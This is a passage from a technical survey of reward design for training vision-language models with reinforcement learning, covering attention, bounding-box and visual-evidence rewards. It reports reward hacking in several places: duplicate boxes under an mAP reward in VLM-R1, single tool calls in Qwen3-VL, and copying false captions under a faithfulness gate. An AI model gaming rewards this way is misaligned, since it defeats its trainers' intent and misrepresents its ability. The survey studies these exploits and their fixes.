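| The same, on the 40% most dependent on the image | 57.1% |
| VPPO, with the factor for whole responses as well | 57.5% |
| PAPO with DAPO | 55.3% |

The random-selection control shows that updating fewer tokens isn't enough on its own. The choice of tokens matters, though the improvement is modest and shrinks to 1.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

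*Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) found that 3.2% of the tokens in the reasoning accounted for 74.1% of the total image-dependence score. But *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (2026) found that training on only the most image-sensitive tokens did worse than ordinary GRPO, because the model also has to learn how to reason from what it sees in the image. Huang and colleagues keep 40% of the tokens, enough to include words such as "since" and "therefore".

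A token can also react to a mask for the wrong reason. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, measured each token's reaction to a heavy mask, $S$, and its reaction to pixel noise too faint to change what the picture shows, $S'$. Many tokens reacted strongly to both. The researchers therefore use the score

$$S \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{S'}{S}\right)$$

leaving out a small constant in the denominator. A token with $S = 2$ keeps a score of 1.8 if $S'$ is 0.2, but only 0.2 if $S'$ is 1.8. This check might also catch cases like the TPO run without noise, where the difference between the images had little to do with their content.

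Tokens with high scores then get up to four times the usual advantage, and the rest get about a tenth of it. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average was 62.5%, compared with 61.2% without the noise check and 60.8% for VPPO. But the method is sensitive to its settings. Raising the lowest weight from 0.10 to 0.15 lowered the average on seven benchmarks by 3.5 points, to below VPPO's. Li and colleagues also compared the settings on the same benchmarks they report. Their DAPO baseline has the same scores as the collapsed run in the PAPO experiments, so the method's 12-point lead over it is weak evidence that the method helps.

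### Rewarding attention

All these methods estimate the model's dependence on the image from a change in its output. The alternative is to reward the model's attention to the visual tokens. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) argues that rewards and token weights such as VPPO's affect attention only indirectly, through the predicted words.

The simplest attention rewards measure how much of the model's attention goes to the image. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) notes that attention to the image fades as a response gets longer, and adds a reward for sustaining it. *RECAP* (2026) uses attention to detect when the model returns to the image, and adjusts token advantages accordingly. Neither measure depends on whether the model attends to the right part of the image.

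*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to account for where in the image the model attends by rewarding the share of attention that falls on non-white pixels. This makes some sense for a diagram on a white page, although attention to a caption or a stray line counts as much as attention to the relevant part. Hardly any pixels in the photograph of the dog are white, so almost any pattern of attention would score close to 1.

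*VAttnPO* (2026) rewards attention to specific parts of the image. It gives a frozen copy of the policy the correct answer and records where that copy attends in the image. Each token in a new response then earns credit according to how well its own attention matches that record. For the question about the cup, the copy would be given the answer "red" and would ideally attend to the cup. If it attended to the dog instead, training would reinforce the mistake, since nobody has marked the cup as the right place.

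Liu and colleagues found that a model can attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. Even with a perfect target, a reward for attention would give such a response full credit for location and would not correct the error.

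## Bounding boxes as rewards

An annotated bounding box gives the reward a marked target in the image, which a reward for attention lacks. The policy outputs the coordinates of a box, and a program compares them with the annotation. The reward is exact and takes little compute because no second model has to judge the response.

### What IoU pays for

Rewards usually compare the predicted and true boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area of their overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around a cup measures 100 by 100 pixels in a 400 by 400 image, a policy that predicts a box covering the whole image gets an IoU of 1/16, or about 0.06. A reward that checks only whether the target lies inside the predicted box would give this answer the maximum score.

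The same position error lowers IoU much more for small objects. If the predicted box has the right size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 0.67 for this cup and 0.11 for a cup 25 pixels wide and high. If the boxes don't overlap, IoU is zero at any distance, so a near miss gets the same reward as a box far from the object. *MedMO* (2026), which trains a model on medical images, therefore uses a generalised IoU, which can fall to −1 and gives different scores to near and distant misses.

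Some looser rules have led to exploits. *GUI-G1* (2025), which trains models to locate buttons and other elements on a screen, found that rewards based on hits or on box area let models exploit box size, and it added a reward term for box size. *MG-Thinker* (2026) uses two thresholds to counter degenerate boxes, giving no reward for an IoU of 0.1 or less and full reward for 0.9 or more. A box around the whole image then earns zero for the cup, but it would still earn 0.2 for an object that fills a fifth of the image.

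### VLM-R1 and the boxes that cost nothing

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on two tasks. In the simpler one, the model draws a single box around the object a phrase describes, and the reward is the IoU plus a point for the right format. The training phrases described appearance and position. On a test that requires more reasoning, such as working out which player is the goalkeeper, GRPO raised accuracy from 56.5% to 63.1%, while supervised training on the same data lowered it to 54.8%.

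The other task was detection. The prompt lists several kinds of object, and the policy has to draw and label a box for every instance. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for detectors. For each class, a program goes down the list of predicted boxes and counts each one as correct if its IoU with an unmatched true box passes a threshold. Average precision is high if the correct boxes come early in the list and no true box is missed. mAP is the mean of this score over classes, and usually over several thresholds.

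COCO's official software, which Shen and colleagues used, leaves out any class that has no ground-truth box in the image. For example, if the prompt lists dog, cat and lamp but the photograph shows only a dog, the software leaves out cat and lamp.

| Boxes in the answer | Plain mAP | mAP with a penalty for surplus boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, cat and lamp | 1 | 1/3 |
| The same dog three times | 1 | 1/3 |

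The software ignores the invented cat and lamp, so naming every class in the prompt doesn't lower the score, and it raises the score whenever a doubtful object turns out to be there. Repeated boxes don't lower the score either if they come after the correct one, because average precision doesn't fall once the software has matched every true box. Several different guesses are better than one. If the third guess at the dog is the first to hit, the score is 1/3, whereas a single miss scores zero.

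The policy learned to do this. Under a reward based on average precision, its outputs grew dramatically longer during training, especially without a KL penalty, and it produced many boxes with identical coordinates. Shen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a factor that penalises surplus boxes:

$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{true boxes}}{\text{predicted boxes}}\right) \times \text{mAP}$$

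The models were tested on a filtered version of COCO, with all 80 classes in every prompt. Each class occurs somewhere in the test set, so the software no longer ignored any of them. The other test, OVDEval, includes misleading labels and adjusts its score so that duplicate boxes don't inflate it.

| Training of the 3B model | Filtered COCO | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 25.46 |
| Supervised | 18.5 | 26.50 |
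| Plain mAP reward | 11.8 | 21.68 |
| mAP with the penalty | 21.1 | 31.01 |

Training on the plain reward left the model worse than before on both tests, so this is reward hacking in the strict sense. Adding the penalty reversed the result, but the improvement was uneven. On OVDEval, the score rose from 13.2 to 55.0 for recognising celebrities and from 21.3 to 47.9 for landmarks, but fell from 47.9 to 42.9 for positions.

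The training data also mattered. These models learned from a dataset whose labels are full descriptions. When Shen and colleagues trained on COCO's one-word labels instead, apparently with the same penalty, the model scored 12.6 on filtered COCO, below its starting point. They suspect the simple labels gave it too little to reason about.

### From too many boxes to too few

Under the plain reward, adding a box for an object raises the expected reward if there is any chance that the object is there. The penalty raises that threshold. Suppose the policy has drawn an accurate box around the dog and could add one for a lamp that may not be in the image. Leaving out the lamp gives a reward of 1 if there is no lamp and 1/2 if there is one. Adding an accurate box gives 1/2 if there is no lamp and 1 if there is. The extra box raises the expected reward only if the lamp is more likely than not to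 be there. If the policy would place the box correctly only half the time, the lamp has to be at least 67% likely.

This penalty encourages caution, much as penalties for invented objects do in descriptions. Shen and colleagues trained models of three sizes and found that precision rose more than recall (the share of true objects found) in all of them, which they attribute to the penalty. Recall still rose from about 34% to 44% for the 3B model, but only from 47.6% to 48.7% for the 32B model, whose mAP rose from 18.6 to 23.0.

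*VisionReasoner* (2025) uses a different formula with the same effect. It matches predicted boxes to true boxes one to one, and the reward is the number of matches with an IoU above 0.5, divided by the larger of the two box counts. In the lamp example, adding the box again raises the expected reward only if the box is more likely than not to be correct. The reward in *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines mean IoU with F1 scores at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, and counts a box only if its label is right. Adding boxes for the invented cat and lamp to the dog box would halve both F1 scores.

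Boxes that a model writes while reasoning have the same weakness. In *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, a policy rewarded only for covering the true boxes listed every possible box until the reward included a precision term. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) sets a fixed limit on the number of boxes and points.

A policy can also stop drawing boxes. This happened in *SpatialCORE* (2026) when reinforcement learning began without supervised examples of the format. The grounding reward stayed between −0.125 and +0.003 and ended at exactly zero. If most boxes lower the reward, a policy scores higher by drawing none. When the model was first trained on supervised examples, the same reinforcement learning kept the reward between 0.15 and 0.33, and 95–100% of responses contained boxes.

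Images without a target need a separate reward rule. *MedMO* gives a neutral reward of 0.5 when the annotation contains no box. If every response gets this reward, a policy that marks a tumour in a healthy scan scores the same as one that marks nothing.

### PerPO: ranking boxes by their error

Box measurements can also supply preference data. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PerPO*, had a policy answer each request for a box 20 times and ranked the answers by IoU. They kept about 3,000 such lists in which the best and worst answers were far apart. With $R_i$ as the IoU of answer $i$ and $h_i$ as the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by that under the reference, the loss is

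$$L = -\sum_{R_i > R_j} w_{ij} \log \sigma\big(\beta(h_i - h_j)\big), \qquad w_{ij} \propto (R_i - R_j)^{\gamma}$$

where the weights for each list add up to one. This is DPO applied to every pair in the list, with more weight on pairs that differ more. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the value that worked best, three answers with IoUs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a weight of 0.41 to the pair of best and worst, and 0.29 to each of the other two pairs.

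All the answers come from the policy itself and consist mainly of coordinates, so good and bad answers differ little in writing style. That should make it harder to learn the preference without the image, although a policy could still learn to favour certain positions, such as the middle of the image. Zhu and colleagues compared results with and without image input and found that PerPO benefited more from the image than DPO did.

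LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on RefCOCOg, a set of descriptions of objects in photographs, rose from 49.4% to 60.0% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Ordinary DPO on the best and worst answers reached 55.9%. Adding more lists kept improving the boxes but lowered the score on LLaVA-Bench, which measures general quality, so the researchers stopped at 3,000 lists.

### Vision-R1: a standard that tightens

In *Vision-R1*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) changed the reward during training. (Another group's reasoning model has the same name.) The reward is the sum of a point for format, the share of true objects found, and the average quality of the predicted boxes. The thresholds rise halfway through training. The table shows how much a single box contributes to the quality term before averaging.

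| IoU of the box | Early phase | Late phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The early phase gives a weak policy rewards to learn from, but no extra reward for improving a box beyond an IoU of 0.75. Zhan and colleagues varied when the switch happened for Griffon-G-7B, which was already good at detection.

| Start of the late phase | mAP on COCO | Average recall |
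|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.2 | 52.2 |
| After a third of training | 41.5 | 54.6 |
| After half of training | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| Never | 39.9 | 56.7 |

Without the switch, the policy found the most objects but also drew many poor boxes, and its mAP ended 0.3 points below the starting point. Zhan and colleagues present the tightening as a way to prevent reward hacking, and this result fits that description, though the drop is small. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which started much weaker, did best without tightening, and its mAP rose from 17.7 to 26.6.

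The best time to switch thus depends on how good the policy already is. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) automates this timing for medical images by tracking the policy's recent performance and tightening the criteria as it improves.

### Ground-R1 and the pull of large regions

A policy can also learn to draw boxes without annotated examples. In *Ground-R1* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the policy draws a box, a program crops and enlarges that region, and the policy answers the question using both the crop and the full image. The reward depends on the answer and its format, not on IoU.

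Cao and colleagues found that large regions earned higher rewards than small ones throughout training with standard GRPO. Small regions therefore received negative advantages on average, and the policy came to favour large, conspicuous regions even when the evidence was in a small one. (The paper swaps the size limits for "large" and "small", but its examples make the intended meaning clear.) In one example, when asked what a person in the background was holding, the policy cropped something in the foreground and answered "remote control" instead of "drinking glass".

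Their correction sorts boxes into three bins by the share of the image they cover, and compares answers within each bin. A second term rewards every answer in the bin with the highest average reward:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\text{bin}}}{\sigma_{\text{bin}}} + \frac{b - \text{mean}(b)}{\text{std}(b)}$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $\mu_{\text{bin}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{bin}}$ are its mean and standard deviation in the bin, and $b$ is 1 for answers in the best bin and 0 for the others. Suppose four answers use large boxes and three are right, while four use small boxes and one is right.

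| Answer | GRPO | Comparison within bins | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, large box | +1 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Wrong, large box | −1 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
| Right, small box | +1 | +1.73 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, small box | −1 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

Under GRPO, the small boxes have an average advantage of −0.5. Comparing boxes within bins raises this to zero, but the second term lowers it to −1, so in this group the full method favours large boxes more than GRPO does. It would favour small boxes in a group where they did better.

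The method still improved results. On V*, the visual search benchmark, accuracy was 85.3% with GRPO and 87.4% with the correction, a difference of four questions. The policy's boxes also matched the annotated evidence better. However, the comparison within bins, which is the part that removes the advantage of large regions, gave 81.7% when used alone, less than GRPO. The bins are also so wide that the "large" and "small" boxes in both of the paper's worked examples belong to the same bin, because every box covers less than a quarter of the image. The better results may therefore have little to do with correcting for size.

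### Revising a failed box

When every answer in a group misses the target, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. *From Failure to Feedback* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sampling one answer, adding a request to revise it, and sampling a group of eight revisions. In one of the paper's examples, the best of eight ordinary answers had an IoU of 0.15, while the best revision had an IoU of 0.75.

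The method also rewards improvement. It calculates an error $\Phi$ from the IoU and the distances between predicted and true coordinates, and gives each revision a bonus in proportion to

$$\Delta = \max\left(0, \frac{\Phi_{\text{first}} - \Phi_{\text{revised}}}{\Phi_{\text{first}}}\right)$$

A revision that halves the error has $\Delta = 0.5$. With the weight Liu and colleagues chose, this adds 2.5 to the reward, and the method also multiplies the revision's advantage by 1.5.

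| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained with | Boxes, RefCOCOg | Counting, PixMo-Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 87.3% | 70.8% |
| Revisions | 88.1% | 73.2% |
| Revisions and the bonus | 88.3% | 75.9% |

Training updates the policy on its revisions, but these tests use a single unrevised answer, so what the policy learned carried over to first attempts.

A reward for improvement can encourage a poor first attempt, as in the method for satellite images that rewarded better second drafts. *SIFThinker* (2025) rewards the quality of the last box in a response plus its gain over the first box. A response whose box quality rises from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 1.0, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.8 earns 1.5. The paper does not report that its policy exploited this incentive.

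Liu and colleagues considered the same risk. They argue that first answers did not deteriorate, citing the usually small average improvement in each group as evidence. Measuring the quality of first answers during training would be a more direct check. The design offers better protection, since all eight revisions start from the same first answer, which normally receives no reward of its own. The policy therefore can't directly increase its reward by making the first answer worse.

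Extra terms like these can also make training unstable. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), a six-part reward for revising boxes, including terms for improvement and efficiency, gave noisy training signals. Replacing it with the IoU of the final box plus a small format reward stabilised training.

### What open model reports disclose

Reports on open models often give less detail than these research papers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists grounding among the reinforcement learning tasks whose answers rules or code can check, but gives no formula for scoring a box. It says rule-based rewards effectively reduce reward hacking, but VLM-R1's plain mAP reward was also a fixed rule, and the policy still learned to exploit it.

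When the Qwen3-VL developers trained models to use image tools, the models tended to exploit the rewards by making a single tool call regardless of what the task required, because one call was enough to score well on the answer and the reasoning. The developers added a reward for matching an estimated number of calls, which, like VLM-R1's penalty, is based on a count.

In the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), which is about models that operate graphical interfaces, the policy earns the reward if its output has the right format and its point falls inside the target's box. Denser rewards worked about equally well. The rule suits the task because a click anywhere on a button usually has the same effect. The policy also can't exploit the reward by changing the size of its prediction, since a point has no size.

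### Does a better box make the answer truer?

Since IoU depends only on coordinates, any improvement in the truth of the text has to come about indirectly.

Some of the papers measured both. In the table, box accuracy is the share of RefCOCOg boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, and POPE is the test of whether objects are present.

| Model and training | Box accuracy | POPE | Answers with a hallucination, MMHal-Bench |
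|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, PerPO | 49.4% → 60.0% | 86.1 → 86.5 | 54% → 57% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, PerPO | 80.7% → 82.4% | 87.5 → 87.6 | 48% → 46% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, PerPO | 71.1% → 79.6% | 88.3 → 88.8 | 41% → 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, group revision | 84.7% → 88.4% | 87.1 → 88.2 | not tested |

The model whose boxes improved most had slightly more hallucinations afterwards. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so each change in the last column amounts to two to four answers. POPE scores rose in every row, but by at most about one point. Vision-R1 shows a similar pattern on general questions. Griffon-G's mAP rose by 1.8 points, but its scores on four question-answering benchmarks rose by only 0.1 or 0.2. These results agree with Geigle and colleagues' earlier finding that adding box-drawing tasks to training barely reduced invented objects in captions.

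Liu and colleagues also had GPT-5 check the reasoning in 995 responses. It found 142 in which the description did not fit the object in the box, compared with 194 for VisionReasoner. The lower count could come from more accurate descriptions or from boxes that moved to the object the text already described.

Boxes help more when they change the model's input. Ground-R1 enlarges the chosen region, and Cao and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning without a box step.

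| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* (small objects) | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.5 | 83.6 |
| GRPO without boxes | 80.1 | 88.4 |
| GRPO with boxes and crops | 85.3 | 89.7 |
| The same, with the size correction | 87.4 | 89.8 |

The box step added 5.2 points on V*, where details are often too small to see in the full image, and 1.3 on POPE. Most of the improvement on POPE came without boxes, and its size is uncertain because Liu and colleagues list a score of 87.1 for the same untrained model.

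## Rewarding the visual evidence given in a chain of reasoning

Many vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning usually includes statements about the image. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, compared a model's errors on diagram-based mathematics problems before and after ordinary GRPO. Errors of logic and calculation fell substantially, but errors in reading the diagrams hardly changed. Several groups have therefore tried to reward the visual evidence that a model gives in its reasoning.

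### True evidence, and an answer that follows from it

Such a reward can test whether the evidence matches the image, or whether the answer follows from the evidence. A response can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a user shows the model the photograph of the dog and asks, "Is there an animal on the sofa?"

| Response | Evidence is true | Answer follows | Answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
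| "A dog is lying on the sofa, so yes." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A dog is lying on the sofa, so no." | Yes | No | No |
| "A cat is lying on the sofa, so yes." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The sofa is empty, so no." | No | Yes | No |
| "The sofa is empty, so yes." | No | No | Yes |

A reward for correct answers gives credit to both the response that invents a cat and the last response, whose answer contradicts its evidence. Requiring the answer to follow from the evidence rules out the last response but not the one with the cat, because a cat is also an animal. False evidence passes this check whenever it leads to the correct answer. Catching it requires comparing the evidence with the image, as Perceval does when it flags false passages.

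### A description that has to replace the image

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, had the policy check its own evidence with the image removed. Each training step has two passes:

1. The policy receives the image and the question, and writes a description, some reasoning and an answer. A right answer earns a reward.
2. The same policy receives only the question and its description, and answers again. If this answer is right, the description counts as sufficient and earns a visual reward.

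Training computes an advantage for each reward separately and adds the two losses with equal weight. CapRL also rewards descriptions that let a reader answer without the image, but it uses a separate model as the reader. Using the policy itself as the reader saves memory, though 20 training steps for a 7B model took about 13 hours instead of 10.5.

The paper defines the visual loss over the tokens of the second pass, which contains the new reasoning and answer but not the description. If the training code does the same, the visual reward mainly trains the policy to answer from descriptions and improves the descriptions only indirectly.

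The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks. Both kinds of training used the same 47,000 examples.

| Base model | Untrained | Answer reward only | With the visual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The visual reward raised all three models' scores by 1.5 to 3.5 points. But on six mathematics and logic benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report that the 7B Vision-SR1 model scored 42.1, compared with 44.2 for ordinary GRPO. At 3B, Vision-SR1 scored 37.2 and GRPO 34.8.

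The visual reward tests whether a description is sufficient to answer the question, not whether it is true. "A cat is lying on the sofa" is enough to answer the question about the animal, whether or not every detail is correct. A description can also include the answer. If the policy can't read an angle in a diagram, it can guess 40° and put that in its description, and the second pass only has to copy the number. Both rewards are then 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the visual reward adds no information about whether the policy read the diagram.

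Li and colleagues measured one kind of shortcut by giving each description and question to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the image, and counting the cases in which the policy had answered correctly but Gemini could not. For the 7B model, the simple average over the seven benchmarks is 8.7% both with and without the visual reward. (The paper reports averages of 9.8% and 10.1%, which may weight the benchmarks differently.) For the 3B model, the simple average falls from 9.1% to 8.4%. The visual reward therefore had little effect on this measure, which would also miss the leaked angle, because Gemini could copy it from the description too. The main text doesn't report how often descriptions gave away the answer.

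### Adding the rewards or multiplying them

Suppose a reliable judge could check the evidence in each response. Let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and $E$ be 1 for true evidence, and 0 otherwise. The two rewards can be added as a bonus, or the evidence can act as a gate that the response must pass before its answer earns anything:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}E, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = A \times E$$

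For a GRPO group of four responses, the results are as follows.

| Response | Sum | Advantage | Gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog, so yes." | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| "A dog, so no." | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "A cat, so yes." | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Empty, so no." | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

The sum still gives credit to a response that gets only the answer or only the evidence right. This matters most when the policy rarely gets both right. If a group consists of one "A cat, so yes" and three "Empty, so no", the sum gives the response with the invented cat an advantage of +1.73. The gate gives all four responses zero, so it doesn't reinforce the invented cat, but the policy also learns nothing from the group.

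A gate also makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. If the judge wrongly rejects the evidence in the first response, that response loses half its reward under the sum and all of it under the gate.

### PEARL: a checklist before the answer

Zhang and colleagues built a gate into their method, PEARL. For each training question, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple questions about the image with short answers that a rule can check. For the question about the animal, the checklist might include "What is lying on the sofa?" The policy answers the whole checklist five times, without reasoning, and $\bar{R}_p$ is the average share of right answers. If it is zero, training skips the main question. Otherwise, the policy answers the main question and PEARL scales each response's advantage:

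$$A_i' = A_i \times \min(\bar{R}_p,\; 0.5)$$

The policy also trains on its checklist answers, with a weight of 0.1.

The gate is easy to pass because, with four checklist questions and five attempts, it takes only one right answer out of 20. If each answer were an independent guess with a 25% chance of being right, the gate would stay closed only 0.3% of the time. Repeated guesses by one model aren't independent, so it would stay closed more often than that. The cap of 0.5 also gives a policy that gets half the checklist right the same weight as one with a perfect score.

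A larger limitation is that the policy answers the checklist separately from the main question, so the factor is the same for every response in the group. "A dog, so yes" and "A cat, so yes" still get equal advantages, even if the policy correctly wrote "dog" on the checklist. PEARL determines how much the policy learns from each question, but doesn't favour responses whose stated evidence is true.

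A policy could also pass some checklists without the image. The instructions given to GPT-4.1 allow checklist items based on facts stated in the main question, and the answers to other items may be easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues found that policies with high checklist scores were much more likely to answer the main question correctly, but this could also happen because some problems have both an easier checklist and an easier main question. They don't report checklist scores with the images removed, which would measure the guessing directly.

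They did add the parts of the method one at a time.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| Plus training on the checklist | 45.8 |
| Plus looser filtering of questions, minus the KL penalty | 46.7 |
| Plus the gate and the scaling | 47.9 |

The gate and scaling account for 1.2 of the 3.7 points. In a separate comparison, setting the weight of checklist training to zero gave 44.8, so the gate probably does little by itself, and practice in answering simple visual questions seems to matter more. A longer checklist that covered more of the image did worse than the shorter one, scoring 45.5. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger base model, GRPO lowered the average from 62.0 to 61.1, while PEARL raised it to 63.5.

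### VAPO: checking the policy while it reasons

A model may read an image correctly at first and lose track of it during a long response. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted reasoning models at different points and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, final accuracy was more than 2 points below its peak. GPT-5 classified 55% of one model's errors as perceptual.

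The researchers stopped the model's reasoning at four fixed points and checked its answer at each. In 15.4% of the cases where its final answer was wrong, the model gave the right answer at one or more of these points. Some of these will be lucky guesses, since the model had four chances. Showing the image again at intervals during the reasoning raised accuracy by about 1.5 points, which is stronger evidence.

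Their training method, VAPO, rewards the policy for staying able to read the image. GPT-5 writes 20 short claims about each training image, half of them false, without seeing the question. After the policy has written a response, VAPO cuts it off at 20 random points, adds a claim each time, and has the policy judge the claim true or false. With $s_k = 1$ for a right judgement at position $a_k$ in a response of length $T$, the perception reward is

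$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T}$$

A check at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. Leaving out the reward for format, the total is

$$R = A + 0.1 \times A \times R_{\text{perc}}$$

This reverses PEARL's gate, because the policy must answer correctly before it receives any perception reward. A right answer with false evidence still earns at least 1. Suppose "A dog, so yes" has a perception reward of 0.9 and "A cat, so yes" has 0.6, perhaps because the policy accepts the false claim "There is a cat" after writing about one. Their total rewards are 1.09 and 1.06. In a group with two responses of each kind, GRPO's normalisation turns this small difference into advantages of +1 and −1. But if neither response affects the policy's judgements of the claims, mentioning the cat doesn't lower the reward, because VAPO never checks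 the statements in the response itself.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 55.9% on ten benchmarks with VAPO, compared with 51.5% with GRPO. Extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller experiment, adding the claims to GRPO as ordinary training questions raised the average from 49.0% to 49.3%, while using the same number of claims in VAPO raised it to 51.0%. Tian and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of attention on the image, which gave 51.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for GRPO and 56.0% for VAPO.

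They considered several ways to earn the perception reward without reasoning better:

- **Very short reasoning.** The policy could answer before it had time to lose track of the image. The condition on $A$ is there to prevent this. Gradually removing it barely changed accuracy (52.3% instead of 52.5%), so the feared exploit either didn't appear or did little harm. The trained model's reasoning averaged 284 tokens, about the same as other reasoning models.
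- **Judging claims from the text.** If a claim concerns the question, the policy may find the answer in its own reasoning. Claims written with the question in view gave 50.6%, compared with 52.5% for claims written without it.
- **Predictable checks.** The policy could learn to depend on the image only at the points where checks occur. Evenly spaced checks gave 52.1% and random ones 52.5%, too small a difference to show that this happened.

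False claims may also sound less plausible than true ones. One example in the paper is the false claim that many of a bus's windows are shattered, which a reader might reject without seeing the bus. People judged that 98% of a sample of claims depended on the image, but the paper doesn't report how well a model judges the claims without the image. The untrained model's judgements fell to nearly 50% right late in its reasoning, which suggests that it could not easily guess the answers. After training, about 90% of its judgements were right throughout its reasoning.

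### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

Vision-SR1, PEARL and VAPO do not directly test whether a response's answer agrees with its reasoning. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, made this agreement a condition of the reward. They call a response faithful if its final answer matches the conclusion of its reasoning. In one unfaithful example, a model reasoned that a room had one curtain, then chose the correct option, two.

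The judge is Qwen3-32B, a language model that is given the question and the response but not the image. It and two other judge models all gave the same verdict on 89–94% of responses, depending on the benchmark.

The researchers first tested five reasoning models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They either added a false caption to the prompt, such as one giving the wrong number of chairs, or began the model's reasoning with a false statement. Both caused large drops in accuracy. An uninformative caption ("This is an image.") made little difference, so the false content caused the drops. The models whose answers best resisted a false opening statement were also unfaithful most often, because they continued the false reasoning and then gave the right answer anyway.

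To find out what training contributes, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 32,000 spatial questions, 15,000 counting questions and, in some runs, 2,100 geometry problems. A right answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, and the right format alone earned 0.1. In runs with augmentation, they added text to 40% of the spatial and counting prompts, split equally among true captions, false captions, correct opening steps of reasoning and incorrect ones. They included true text because a policy that saw only false captions could learn to reject every caption without looking at the image.

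Accuracy rose during training in all these runs, while faithfulness on ordinary questions generally fell. With augmentation, accuracy under false captions came close to its normal level, but false starts remained harder to resist. Faithfulness still declined. The paper plots these results without listing the values. It also warns that differences between random seeds were sometimes larger than the effect of changing the training data.

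The researchers then gave credit for a right answer only if the judge also found it consistent with the reasoning. This is a gate on agreement:

$$R = A \times F$$

where $F$ is 1 for a faithful response and 0 otherwise, leaving out the format reward. It worked as intended on ordinary questions, where reasoning and answers stayed in agreement and the share of responses that were both right and faithful generally rose. However, the trained models also relied too much on misleading text.

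Combining this reward with augmentation made training unstable, and the output often collapsed. In one example, the policy trained with both was asked what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and was given a false caption that named celery sticks. It copied the caption as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks". A policy trained with augmentation but without the faithfulness condition described the scene step by step and correctly answered "carrot sticks". In another example, the policy trained with both made a false start in its reasoning, then wrote only "Therefore, the answer is 'right'" and answered "right" to a yes-or-no question.

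The rewards can favor a policy that copies captions over one that reads the image. Half the captions in training are true, so a policy that copies every caption is right half the time, and its reasoning always agrees with its answer. A policy that ignores the captions and reads the image might be right 60% of the time, with reasoning that agrees with its answer in 80% of those cases. It would then meet both conditions only 48% of the time, compared with 50% for the copying policy.

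| Policy, on prompts with captions | Answer reward | Reward with the faithfulness condition |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the caption | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reads the image | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The faithfulness condition reverses the order. The numbers are invented, but the researchers give the same explanation, that this reward gives unusually high scores on prompts with true captions or true starts. A policy that could recognise false captions would score higher than both, but they suspect the base model couldn't do this. They illustrate the shortcut with two examples and don't report how often it occurred.

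An even simpler way to pass is to give no reasoning, which the judge's instructions count as consistent. The judge also requires only that the reasoning agree with the final conclusion, which is weaker than requiring the conclusion to follow from the visual evidence. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a picture with a false caption saying it contained no bananas. The model wrote that there were clearly four, then took the caption as a premise and answered zero. The judge's rules would count this response as faithful because the reasoning, including that premise, agrees with the answer.

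A judge that also checked the reasoning against the image could have rejected the celery sticks. It would have to assess what the evidence means, because searching for expected words would reward a policy for stuffing its reasoning with keywords.

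## A controlled test of which visual rewards are exploited

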